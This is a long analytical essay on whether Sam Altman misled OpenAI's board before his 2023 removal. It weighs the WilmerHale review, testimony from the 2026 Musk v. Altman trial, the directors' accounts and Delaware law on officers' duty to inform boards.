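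Altman may also have deceived himself, a possibility between carelessness and deliberate deception. Sue Yoon, a former director, told The New Yorker that he was "not this Machiavellian villain" but could convince himself of the shifting realities of his sales pitches. Someone like that would often make convenient errors and sincerely believe them. The four incidents fit her description about as well as they fit lying, so a fifth of the same kind wouldn't help much in telling the two apart.

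Evidence of what Altman knew at the time would help more. There is some from the GPT-4 Turbo episode, when Kwon told Murati on Slack that he was "confused where sam got that impression". But that message shows only that Altman was wrong. Proof that Altman had seen the panel's decision on the GPT-4 features before the December meeting would be much stronger, as would confirmation from Yoon that Altman had demanded Murati's silence.

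The directors got one chance to hear Altman's side after the firing. On a tense call, they pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, and people on the call told The New Yorker that he answered, "I can't change my personality." One board member took this to mean that he lied and would go on lying. Altman doesn't remember saying it, and suggested he might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. Neither reading is convincing. He had just lost his job and may not have chosen his words carefully, and the remark could equally be an admission that he avoids conflict, which he concedes he does.

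The directors would have learned more by asking Altman about specific incidents beforehand. Toner acknowledged in her deposition that Altman and Brockman had no opportunity to give their side, and that the board had not pulled their personnel files, according to Field and Lopatto. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* describes a secret 15-minute video call on the afternoon before the firing. It reports that the four directors had been talking without Altman's knowledge for months, while The New Yorker reports weeks. In either case, they had time to question him. Altman testified that when they fired him, they told him only that he hadn't been consistently candid and refused to explain why.

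The directors' fear that Altman would shut the discussions down explains why they didn't show him the memo, but not why they couldn't ask him about the features or the Indian test in the ordinary course of business. Perhaps they did ask. If they didn't, the incidents are no less true, since the features lacked approval whether or not Altman had an excuse, but the conclusion about his intent is much less certain than the facts. Zvi argues that if Hagey's facts are right, either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members are "outright lying". He overlooks the possibility that they described the incidents honestly and misjudged why Altman behaved as he did.

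It is also unclear how much these incidents drove the decision. The meeting about the GPT-4 features took place eleven months before the removal. According to a summary of Field's article, Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever provided the documentation behind the decision. Perhaps the directors had long been convinced but lacked the votes, or perhaps they had let the earlier incidents go and saw them differently once two senior executives told them that Altman lied. New evidence can justify reinterpreting an old incident, but suspicion can also change how it looks, and the directors would have had trouble telling which was influencing them.

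### What has D'Angelo said?

Adam D'Angelo seems to have given no public account of this, sworn or unsworn. Big Technology doesn't list him among the witnesses for the first two weeks of the trial, when Toner and McCauley appeared by video, and Heath doesn't list a deposition from him among the unsealed papers. He did not immediately respond when WIRED asked him to comment on Brockman's testimony.

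His vote to fire Altman is the best evidence of what he thought in November 2023, but it doesn't show which incidents persuaded him. He could have accepted Toner's account of the GPT-4 features and doubted the story about her seat, or cared mainly about what the executives were saying.

D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat when Altman returned, and WIRED reports that he was still a director at the time of the trial. Altman had suggested him in a text to Nadella, proposing a board of "bret, larry summers, adam", meaning Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Altman's supporters can argue that D'Angelo probably wouldn't have stayed if he thought Altman was a habitual liar. He might also have stayed because he did think so and wanted to keep an eye on Altman, since Toner and McCauley were leaving and he was the only independent director left who could.

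D'Angelo also had a conflict of interest. His company, Quora, launched a chatbot in February 2023 that competed with ChatGPT, and Brockman testified that he wanted D'Angelo off the board or at least excluded from some of its business. That gives Altman's side a reason to question D'Angelo's vote, but it hardly explains why Altman would then want him on the new board.

As a sitting director, D'Angelo has duties to OpenAI that would discourage him from discussing board meetings in public, so his silence is weak evidence for either side. If he attended the December 2022 meeting, he could say whether Altman told the board that the panel had approved all three features. He could also say whether Altman ever told him that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

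## How have OpenAI and Altman answered?

OpenAI has relied mostly on an outside investigation, after which Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Altman has testified that he was not trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy used Sutskever's deposition to suggest that the directors were not equipped to handle the situation, and that Toner may have been too fond of a competitor.

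### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023, three weeks after Altman's removal, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, interviewed several firms before choosing two WilmerHale lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). Ronan Farrow told The Verge that the departing directors had made an investigation a condition of leaving.

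OpenAI reports that WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, their advisers and OpenAI executives. Sutskever testified that the firm's lawyers interviewed him. WilmerHale could question people on both sides using the company's own records, which no journalist could do. It also looked into issues that nobody had raised with the old board.

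The committee published a summary on 8 March 2024. Most of the findings in it have little to do with whether Altman was candid.

| Published finding | Bearing on Altman's candor |
|---|---|
| Trust between the old board and Altman broke down | Little, since trust can break down without any deception |
| The November announcement accurately gave the board's reasons | The directors meant the charge, but they could have been wrong |
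| The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or partners | None on what he told the directors |
| The board acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman | Weakens the directors' conclusions about his intent |
| The board acted within its broad discretion | Little, since a board can fire a chief executive who has been candid |
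| Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" | Rules out only conduct so bad that the board had to fire him |

The summary helps Altman by disposing of the speculation about embezzlement, since WilmerHale found that the decision had nothing to do with OpenAI's finances.

The finding about product safety is compatible with the former directors' complaint that Altman misinformed them about safety approvals for GPT-4. A director can think a feature is harmless and still worry that the chief executive told her a panel had approved it when the panel hadn't.

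### Does "did not mandate removal" mean that he was candid?

If WilmerHale had confirmed that Altman gave the directors a false assurance about GPT-4, it could still have concluded that the directors were free to warn him, require written safety approvals from then on, and keep him. His conduct would then not have mandated removal, even though he had not been candid.

The summary contains no finding that Altman had been candid, though such a finding would have been far more useful to OpenAI. If WilmerHale had found that the directors had their facts wrong, I doubt the committee would have left that out. I also doubt that Taylor and Summers would have given Altman his seat back if the firm had shown them a string of proven lies to the board. My guess is that WilmerHale found some substance in the complaints, or couldn't settle them, and that the committee thought OpenAI was better off with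 Altman anyway.

The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* quotes Taylor telling reporters that trust had broken down "between the prior board, and Sam and Greg". The summary mentions only the breakdown with Altman. Neither Taylor's quoted remark nor the summary explains the cause. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) describes the board as trying to "close the door" on the episode.

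Taylor also said that "we" had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The board consisted of Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo until three new directors joined that day, so D'Angelo apparently agreed, less than four months after voting to fire Altman. Neither his agreement nor his decision to stay on the board shows whether he thought Altman had been candid.

The new board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These changes address weaknesses that the Startup Fund and the test in India exposed, but they are a weak admission of fault, since boards often adopt such measures after a crisis.

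### Is there a written report?

WilmerHale almost certainly didn't write a report on its investigation. Farrow said that he and Andrew Marantz had confirmed that the firm's findings were "kept to oral briefings", and Tech Brew also reports that there was no written report. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this, because it describes WilmerHale briefing the committee several times and doesn't mention a report. The lawyers presumably kept notes of their interviews, but nobody has published them.

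Farrow contrasted this with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to hundreds of published pages. The comparison is a little harsh, since those were public companies with enormous accounting frauds. OpenAI also had an understandable reason to avoid a written report, because Musk first sued shortly before the review ended and his lawyers would certainly have asked for it. Still, without a report, outsiders have to take the committee's word for what WilmerHale found.

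How far that word can be relied on depends partly on the committee's independence. Farrow described Taylor and Summers as directors whom Altman had "helped install". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman testified that he would return only if the old board left and a new one came in that was "stable" and "would work with me". But Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, though he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

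I think pressure from the staff is a bigger worry than friendship with Altman. Taylor and Summers knew that almost the whole staff had threatened to leave when the previous board fired him. Even completely independent directors would have been reluctant to reach a conclusion that might provoke the same threat again.

Farrow also asked Altman whether anyone besides the two directors overseeing the review had received the oral briefing. Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow that this was a lie, though Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed. The dispute matters because directors who weren't briefed would have little information about the review beyond an announcement of about 800 words. The directors who joined later could settle it by saying whether they were briefed.

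The trial added very little about the review. Musk asked the judge to exclude it, arguing in part that OpenAI was disclosing its legal advice selectively. The pretrial order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists the five exhibits in dispute: board resolutions, the press release, two sets of emails about media coverage, and a social media post by Murati. None is a report by WilmerHale, and the judge saw no basis for admitting any of them.

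### What did Taylor and Summers say to the former directors?

Taylor and Summers replied to Toner and McCauley's Economist article in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the former directors' account and cited the WilmerHale review. They also wrote that in six months of almost daily contact with OpenAI, they had found Altman very forthcoming.

This goes further than the review's summary because two directors are vouching for Altman's candor from their own experience. If they are right, it counts against the idea that he can't help lying to whoever supervises him. But they were describing the months after he lost his job over candor, when he had strong reason to be careful. Like the old board, they also couldn't easily notice what he left out.

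Taylor testified at the trial in May 2026. DW reports that he described a formal takeover offer for OpenAI from a group led by Musk's company xAI. The press accounts don't quote him on Altman's candor. If he had defended it, the pretrial order would have stopped him from telling jurors that an independent investigation supported his view.

### Altman's testimony

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination of Altman on 12 May by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so, then changed his answer to yes, according to Quartz (2026). Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

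Altman was less direct when Molo asked if he had misled people he did business with. He replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo pointed out that this didn't answer the question and asked again, and Altman said, "I do not think so."

Altman's main answer to the directors was that he had not meant to mislead them. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, quotes him as saying that he had only been trying to make safe AI and distribute it. He said he felt bad about the misunderstandings, "but that was never my intent". This is a reasonable defense against a charge of lying, but a weaker one against the board's actual charge of a lack of candor, which doesn't require intent.

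Misunderstanding also explains some incidents better than others. Altman could have misunderstood what the safety panel had approved in 2022. A misunderstanding is much harder to see in the case of the Startup Fund, where the complaint is that he didn't tell the directors he owned it.

When Molo brought up the board's statement about candor, Altman said, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and added that "they asked me to come back the next morning." The invitation gives his doubts some support, because directors who were sure he was a habitual liar would be unlikely to want him back within a day. But by then they were facing the possible collapse of the company, which may also explain why they asked.

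Altman's doubts are also awkward for OpenAI. WilmerHale had concluded that the November announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", and the only reason in that announcement was lack of candor. If the directors had another motive, WilmerHale missed it in the investigation that OpenAI relies on. The pretrial order made it hard for anyone to point this out in front of the jury.

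Molo then named four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree with it. When Molo quoted McCauley's remark about a "toxic culture of lying", Altman said he did "not hear" her testimony, according to Futurism. He may have meant only that he wasn't in the courtroom, but he was a defendant and the testimony was widely reported. His disagreement also isn't convincing if, as he claimed, he didn't know what the witnesses had said.

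Molo could have pressed Altman for specifics by asking when he learned about the test in India, what he told the directors in December 2022, and whether he told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner gone. The reports of the cross-examination don't include any of these questions. They mostly describe Molo reciting what other people thought of Altman's character, and at one point Judge Gonzalez Rogers reminded jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence." The same caution applies to DW's report that seven former OpenAI officials had called Altman untrustworthy, because it comes from one of Molo's questions.

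Altman was more specific about conflicts of interest. Molo asked about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, which Axios lists as Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. If the board's records confirm this, it is a good answer about those companies and would make Shivon Zilis's worry about the Helion deal less important, though it doesn't cover the Startup Fund.

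Molo also challenged Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator. His Senate answer may have been literally true, but it left out something a listener would probably have wanted to know. Toner has the same complaint about how he described his finances to the board. The Senate testimony makes it somewhat more believable, but doesn't show what he told the directors about Y Combinator.

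Altman's testimony about a text exchange with Musk came closer to the trait that several colleagues describe. Musk had called a Microsoft investment a "bait and switch", and Altman had agreed that it felt bad. Altman testified that he was just trying to calm Musk down. Molo later asked him whether he tells people what he thinks they want to hear, whether or not it is true. The text to Musk isn't a clear example, since Altman may really have felt bad about the investment, but he did explain it by the effect he wanted it to have on Musk.

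Altman gave Farrow a more revealing answer than any he gave in court. He attributed the complaints about him to a tendency to please people and avoid conflict. He said this had caused problems, especially earlier in his career, and that he had at least partly overcome it. The tendency could explain why Murati heard him say opposite things to different people, even if he never planned to deceive them. It could also explain why he assured directors that a safety panel had approved GPT-4's features, which they would have wanted to hear. But a board can't supervise a chief executive who tells it what it wants to hear, even if he means well.

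Altman's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that Musk's case was "character assassination" and that Altman had "no real opportunity" to defend himself under Molo's questioning. The second complaint is fair, because Molo chose the subjects of the cross-examination. But Savitt questioned Altman before and after Molo did, and could have asked about any of the incidents the directors described. According to the reports, his questions after Molo's were mainly about Musk and how Altman's return to OpenAI came about. That was probably sensible, because the jury didn't have to decide whether Altman misled the board, but it means Altman's fullest sworn defense leaves out most of the accusations.

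In closing arguments, Molo told jurors that the defendants could not win if the jury didn't believe Altman. Eddy replied that "every other important witness in the case corroborates" him, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). She was comparing Altman's account of OpenAI's early years with Musk's, and she had some support there, including from Sutskever. But four important witnesses had contradicted Altman on his honesty with colleagues and directors.

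### Were the directors the real problem?

At Sutskever's deposition, Eddy asked him where Toner and McCauley lived, whether they came to board meetings in person, and whether he considered them experts in AI safety. Sutskever believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time and thought she had not attended every meeting in person. The lawyers argued over the question about expertise, and he never answered it.

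Before firing Altman, experienced directors would probably have had someone check Sutskever's memo, asked Altman to respond to the main allegations, and found a successor who wanted the job. Sutskever and WilmerHale both criticized the process, which is a good reason to distrust the directors' judgment about what Altman intended and whether firing him would work.

The directors' inexperience would not make what Altman told them any more accurate. Inexperienced directors who live far from the office and know little about the technology are easier to mislead and depend more on the chief executive's candor. If OpenAI is right that Toner and McCauley were badly placed to understand the company, Altman had more to explain to them.

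Eddy also suggested that Toner was close to Anthropic. She asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, and about its connection to Holden Karnofsky, who led it and is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's association. Such an indirect connection to a competitor is weak evidence that Toner was biased.

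Toner's October 2023 policy paper is better evidence. She wrote it with colleagues at Georgetown, and it contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Directors seldom criticize their own company in print while praising a competitor, and Sutskever called publishing it "a strange thing for her to do". Altman also tried to get her off the board because of the paper, which gave her a personal reason to want him out first.

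But Toner had only one of the four votes. Sutskever disliked her article and voted with her anyway, and he had been considering Altman's removal long before it came out. The article may have hardened Toner's position, but it can't explain why Sutskever brought his concerns to her.

### The merger talks with Anthropic

OpenAI's lawyers got their most striking material from events on the weekend after Altman's removal. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said that on a call on Saturday 18 November, or possibly Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach.

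The directors then held a call with Anthropic leaders including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, which he couldn't identify. He said he opposed it but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and Toner seemed the most supportive. The talks ended very quickly.

The trial coverage doesn't seem to include Toner's version of the talks or a reply from Anthropic. Sutskever was on both calls, so he knows what people said, but his ranking of the directors' enthusiasm is an impression he formed during a chaotic weekend, and he was the one person who hated the idea. Toner or the Amodeis could say who made the first approach.

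The talks about Anthropic running OpenAI came after the board voted to fire Altman, and nothing in Sutskever's testimony suggests that anyone planned them beforehand. The timing could still look suspicious, because Toner praised Anthropic in October, helped fire Altman in November, and within about two days was discussing whether Anthropic should run the company. But the board had just lost its chief executive and was losing its staff, so it had an obvious reason to look for leaders elsewhere.

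The idea also had a precedent at OpenAI. Tech Brew reports that Dario Amodei had pushed for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. It would require the company to stop competing with another firm that was closer to building AGI safely, and to give that firm its resources. In 2019 he found out that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. That veto might have been one of the practical obstacles in 2023, though Sutskever didn't mention it.

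Even if Toner wanted Anthropic to take over from the start, the safety panel had still approved only one of the three GPT-4 features, and Altman still owned the Startup Fund. Her motives matter more where the evidence depends on her memory, such as what Altman told the directors about those features. They also matter for how harshly she judged him, because someone who wants a chief executive gone will be quicker to call a mistake a lie. The best way to check her account would be to ask the other people who attended the meeting, most of whom had no reported connection to Anthropic.

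### The employees' letter

The employees' letter was part of what Good Morning America's *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (2024) calls an "employee revolt". Altman's supporters can reasonably ask why so many employees would have wanted him back if he were as dishonest as the directors thought.

The letter is decent evidence that most of the staff preferred Altman to the board's plan, and that the directors had failed to justify themselves. But it is very weak evidence about what Altman told the board, because most of the people who signed had never attended a board meeting and would probably have signed whether or not he had misled the directors.

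They had other reasons to sign. Many held equity that could have lost much of its value if OpenAI collapsed. Threatening to leave was less risky than usual because Microsoft was preparing to hire Altman and other staff if necessary, according to Satya Nadella's testimony, reported by ABC7 News. And once most of a company has signed a letter like this, being among the few who haven't is uncomfortable.

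The letter did show how little power the board had. Molo played jurors a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman said the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". Altman was conceding that the directors couldn't keep him out after firing him. Luciano-Adams reads too much into the remark by treating it as an apparent acknowledgment that Altman controlled the board and impeded its work.

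Murati and Sutskever had both accused Altman of dishonesty, yet they signed the employee letter to save the company. Other employees' signatures therefore don't show that they believed he was honest.

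## What would count as misleading a board, and did the trial decide it?

The jury in Musk v. Altman did not decide, and was not asked to decide, whether Altman misled OpenAI's board. It found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. People who still argue about whether the directors were misled often mean different things by "misled."

### Four meanings of "misled"

| Meaning | Example | What a critic would have to show |
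|---|---|---|
| A knowing falsehood | A chief executive tells directors that a safety panel approved a feature, although he has read its refusal | What he said, that it was false, and that he knew |
| A half-truth | He truthfully tells them he has no shares in the company, but leaves out that he owns a fund carrying its name | What he said, what he left out, and the wrong impression this gave |
| Silence about a material fact | He doesn't mention that a partner released a model without its safety review | That he knew, and that the fact mattered to the directors |
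| A false statement to an executive that distorts what reaches the board | He tells his technology chief that lawyers have waived a review, and she repeats this to a director in good faith | That the statement was false, and how it affected what the directors heard |

Only the knowing falsehood is a lie in the ordinary sense, but the board's charge about candor covers half-truths and silence too.

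False statements to executives are the hardest to trace because they can distort the board's information even if nobody repeats them. An executive who believes that the lawyers have cleared a launch has no reason to warn the directors, so there would be no message to the board, and the directors would not know they had missed one. But if the executive checks and finds out the truth in time, as Murati testified she did, the board's information may be unaffected.

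### What an officer owes the board in Delaware

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law governs its officers' duties to it, even though they work in San Francisco. Officers are the senior managers a board appoints. Their duties are fiduciary, meaning they must act carefully and loyally for the corporation's benefit, not their own. Altman was both an officer and a director.

In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court held that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. It had never expressly said so before, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *Gantler v. Stephens*. A small bank holding company had put itself up for sale, and its chairman and chief executive did not keep the rest of the board properly informed about the bidding, as Caddell recounts in *Gantler v. Stephens*. The court reversed the dismissal of the stockholders'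 claims, so the case could proceed, but it did not find that anyone had broken a duty.

Allen Matkins, a California law firm, objects to the ruling, arguing that officers' duties should come from agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf, because officers are agents of the corporation and directors are not. Under that approach, a chief executive would still have a duty to pass on information, because agency law explicitly imposes one.

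O'Hare (2019) argued that the few relevant cases had not fully settled whether Delaware officers had such a duty toward their boards, and recommended that public companies write the duty into their bylaws for the chief executive and chief financial officer. OpenAI's directors could have tried something similar by requiring Altman to send them every decision of the safety panel. It would have been much easier to establish whether he had sent them the decisions than whether he had been candid.

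The law became clearer in January 2023, ten months before the removal, when Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers have a duty of oversight. Laster was a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in corporate disputes. Stockholders had accused the defendant, McDonald's former head of human resources David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Under the ruling, officers must make a good-faith effort to gather the information they need, report it upward, and either deal with warning signs or pass them on. Most officers have this duty only for their own area, but a chief executive has it for the whole company.

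Laster relied partly on agency law. An agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal (here, the board) facts that the principal would want or that are material to the agent's duties, unless the agent has a superior duty to withhold them. The rule covers facts the agent knew or should have known, so a chief executive can't always excuse his silence by saying that nobody told him.

The ruling let the case against Fairhurst proceed, but Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the suit about five weeks later. Stockholders who want to sue on a company's behalf must normally first ask its board to sue, or show that asking would be futile. The dismissal left the January ruling on officers' duties in place, but no judge had found that Fairhurst broke them.

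### When does a fact matter enough?

In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the rule that information is material to directors if it is relevant and important enough to matter when they are carefully making a decision. Investors alleged that the chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson had negotiated a poor merger while in line for a lucrative pay package at the combined company. He had seen a presentation about the package and had not shared it with his board. The majority held that the investors had adequately alleged that this information was material, and reversed the lower court's dismissal.

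One justice dissented, as Sherry explains in *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged* (2020). The board already knew that the chief executive would probably get a raise, and the dissenter thought the details added nothing material. Altman's defenders could make the same argument about the Startup Fund if the directors knew the fund existed and just didn't know who owned it. That argument would be weaker under the majority's approach, because the size of a conflict of interest can matter as much as its existence.

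The Towers Watson directors were deciding whether to approve a merger. OpenAI's directors often received information when they had nothing to vote on, and nothing published shows that they were voting on GPT-4's features in December 2022. A false assurance about the features might therefore be hard to call material under a test tied to a decision. The agency rule fits the board's complaint better because it requires only that the directors would have wanted to know the fact in order to do their job.

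All of these decisions concern businesses with stockholders, which OpenAI's nonprofit does not have. That affects who can sue, but it shouldn't change the duty itself much, because a nonprofit's board depends on its chief executive for information just as a company's board does.

### Breaking the duty without being liable for it

An officer can fail to inform the board properly and still win in court. In *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner* (2010), which Laster followed, the Court of Chancery held that officers must give a superior officer or the board material information about the work entrusted to them. But officers are liable for withholding it only if they acted disloyally or with gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law is close to recklessness. For failures of oversight, Laster required bad faith.

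A chief executive who repeatedly gave his directors careless assurances about safety might therefore have breached his duty without owing anyone money. The claims that Altman did nothing unlawful and that he failed in his duty to the board could both be true.

Judges have also been more hesitant to fault officers for silence than for other misconduct. Laster discusses a 2005 case about the airline Tower Air, whose officers allegedly did nothing when the company's safety director told them of aircraft maintenance problems. A federal appeals court thought only bad faith could explain that inaction. It was "less sure" about the allegation that the officers had failed to report the problems to the directors, and left that question open.

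The court was less hesitant in a case about the insurer AIG, where the silence allegedly concealed frauds that had inflated the company's value by billions of dollars. It inferred from the complaint that two senior officers had known of misconduct and hidden it from the independent directors "despite having a fiduciary duty to speak". Like Altman, both officers also sat on the board, but nothing the OpenAI directors have described is comparable to the alleged frauds at AIG.

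### Why a board needs less evidence than a court

A board can dismiss a chief executive because it no longer trusts him, without proving a breach of duty, although his contract may entitle him to a payment if the board has no specific cause. Laster remarks that an officer who denied having to keep the board informed "would not hold that position for long". He adds that a board may decide firing an officer is enough and never sue.

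McDonald's took this course with its chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook. According to Laster's opinion, the directors learned in October 2019 that he was in a prohibited relationship with an employee. They ordered outside lawyers to investigate on 18 October and dismissed him without cause on 1 November. The company's public explanation was brief, but it did mention the relationship.

The board of Hampshire, a sweater company, also acted on incomplete evidence. In late 2006 it asked the company's founder and chief executive, Ludwig Kuttner, to resign after preliminary findings about possible financial improprieties, according to Quimbee's *Hampshire Group, Ltd. v. Kuttner*. The court did not rule until July 2010. Potter Anderson's *Hampshire Group Ltd. v. Kuttner* reports that the court found that two other former officers had breached their duty of loyalty. If the board had waited for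 the ruling, Kuttner could have stayed in charge for more than three years longer.

Boards can also reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court would require, because they are making a different kind of decision. In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. A director who thought there was a 40 percent chance that the chief executive was lying to the board could reasonably vote to replace him, even though the same evidence should not win a lawsuit. The director would still have to consider the harm that firing him might do, which OpenAI's directors badly underestimated.

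Directors often first hear of a problem secondhand. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on what officers tell them, but they can't consciously ignore warnings of wrongdoing. Two of OpenAI's most senior executives told its independent directors that Altman was dishonest. Some of what they reported was secondhand, but the directors would have been negligent, in the everyday sense, if they had ignored it.

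Jurors can't follow up such reports themselves. They depend on the witnesses the lawyers call, and the rules of evidence, including the hearsay rule, generally limit witnesses to what they saw or heard themselves. If Sutskever had told the jury that Y Combinator pushed Altman out, Altman's lawyers could not have found out whether it was true by questioning him, because he had heard it from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap.

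Under the hearsay rule, a judge may let jurors hear what was in a memo to explain why the directors acted, while telling them not to treat it as proof that its allegations are true. Witnesses can also repeat what an opposing party told them, which is why Murati could testify about Altman's remarks on legal advice. Sutskever had heard about those remarks only from her, so his testimony about them would have added very little. The Sutskever memo could therefore be good evidence of what worried the directors while proving little about what Altman did.

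### The verdict

Musk originally brought 26 claims. In an April 2026 court filing, OpenAI (2026) still listed all four that the judge had let go forward in January. The two fraud claims had evidently been dropped by the verdict, because the ruling quoted by Fortune (2026) mentions only charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The fraud claims most directly concerned deception, but they alleged that OpenAI had deceived Musk, not its board. Microsoft faced a related claim that it had aided the breach of trust.

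On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to Michigan Public (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims as untimely, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Microsoft won on the same ground.

Daily Journal reports that the judge had earlier turned down the defendants' requests to end the case over the deadline, because Musk offered a different timeline that put his claims within the three-year limit for breach of charitable trust. The jurors therefore had to decide whose timeline was right.

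The jurors' answer depended on events well before Altman's removal. Musk filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so a three-year limit reaches back to August 2021, and the jurors had to consider roughly what he knew, or should have known, by then. That was 16 months before Altman's disputed assurance about the GPT-4 features and more than two years before the board fired him. A juror could therefore have believed everything Toner and McCauley said about Altman and still voted for OpenAI.

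The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, according to The Decoder (2026), but both sides have made too much of the result. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when. Altman's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters the jury had found that Musk told "stories, not facts". Savitt can fairly claim only that the jurors rejected Musk's account of when he found out.

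Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports that in the second week of testimony, Judge Gonzalez Rogers was still describing the case as a question of whom the jurors would believe. But the jurors could decide the case without forming a view of Altman's honesty, and neither they nor the judge made any reported finding on whether he was candid with the board.

If Musk had won, the judge might have had to consider whether Altman misled the board. Musk wanted her to remove Altman from his post, and Bloomberg reports that she, not the jury, would have chosen the remedies. Altman's record with his previous directors would have been an obvious issue in that decision. She dismissed the claims, so she had no remedies to decide.

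Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal might be difficult. The question of when someone learned something is largely factual, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. No decision on an appeal seems to have been reported. Even if Musk won the appeal, the result would most likely be further proceedings about his donations and OpenAI's structure, with the directors' complaints again a side issue.

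### Could anybody else decide it?

Altman owed the duty to keep the board informed to OpenAI's nonprofit, so a claim that he broke it would belong to the nonprofit. Musk originally brought three claims on the nonprofit's behalf, but OpenAI notes that the court dismissed them because he lacked standing to pursue remedies for it. The nonprofit could sue Altman itself, but its board reinstated him and has expressed full confidence in him. Delaware's attorney general, who oversees the state's charities, could also act, but does not seem to have brought any case about Altman's candor.

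At least one regulator has reportedly looked at some of the same communications. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, was examining Altman's internal messages as part of an investigation into whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. The commission doesn't seem to have announced any charges or findings. Its silence doesn't clear Altman, because it often closes investigations without announcing it. The investigation was also about investors rather than directors, and a chief executive can be honest with one group while keeping things from the other.
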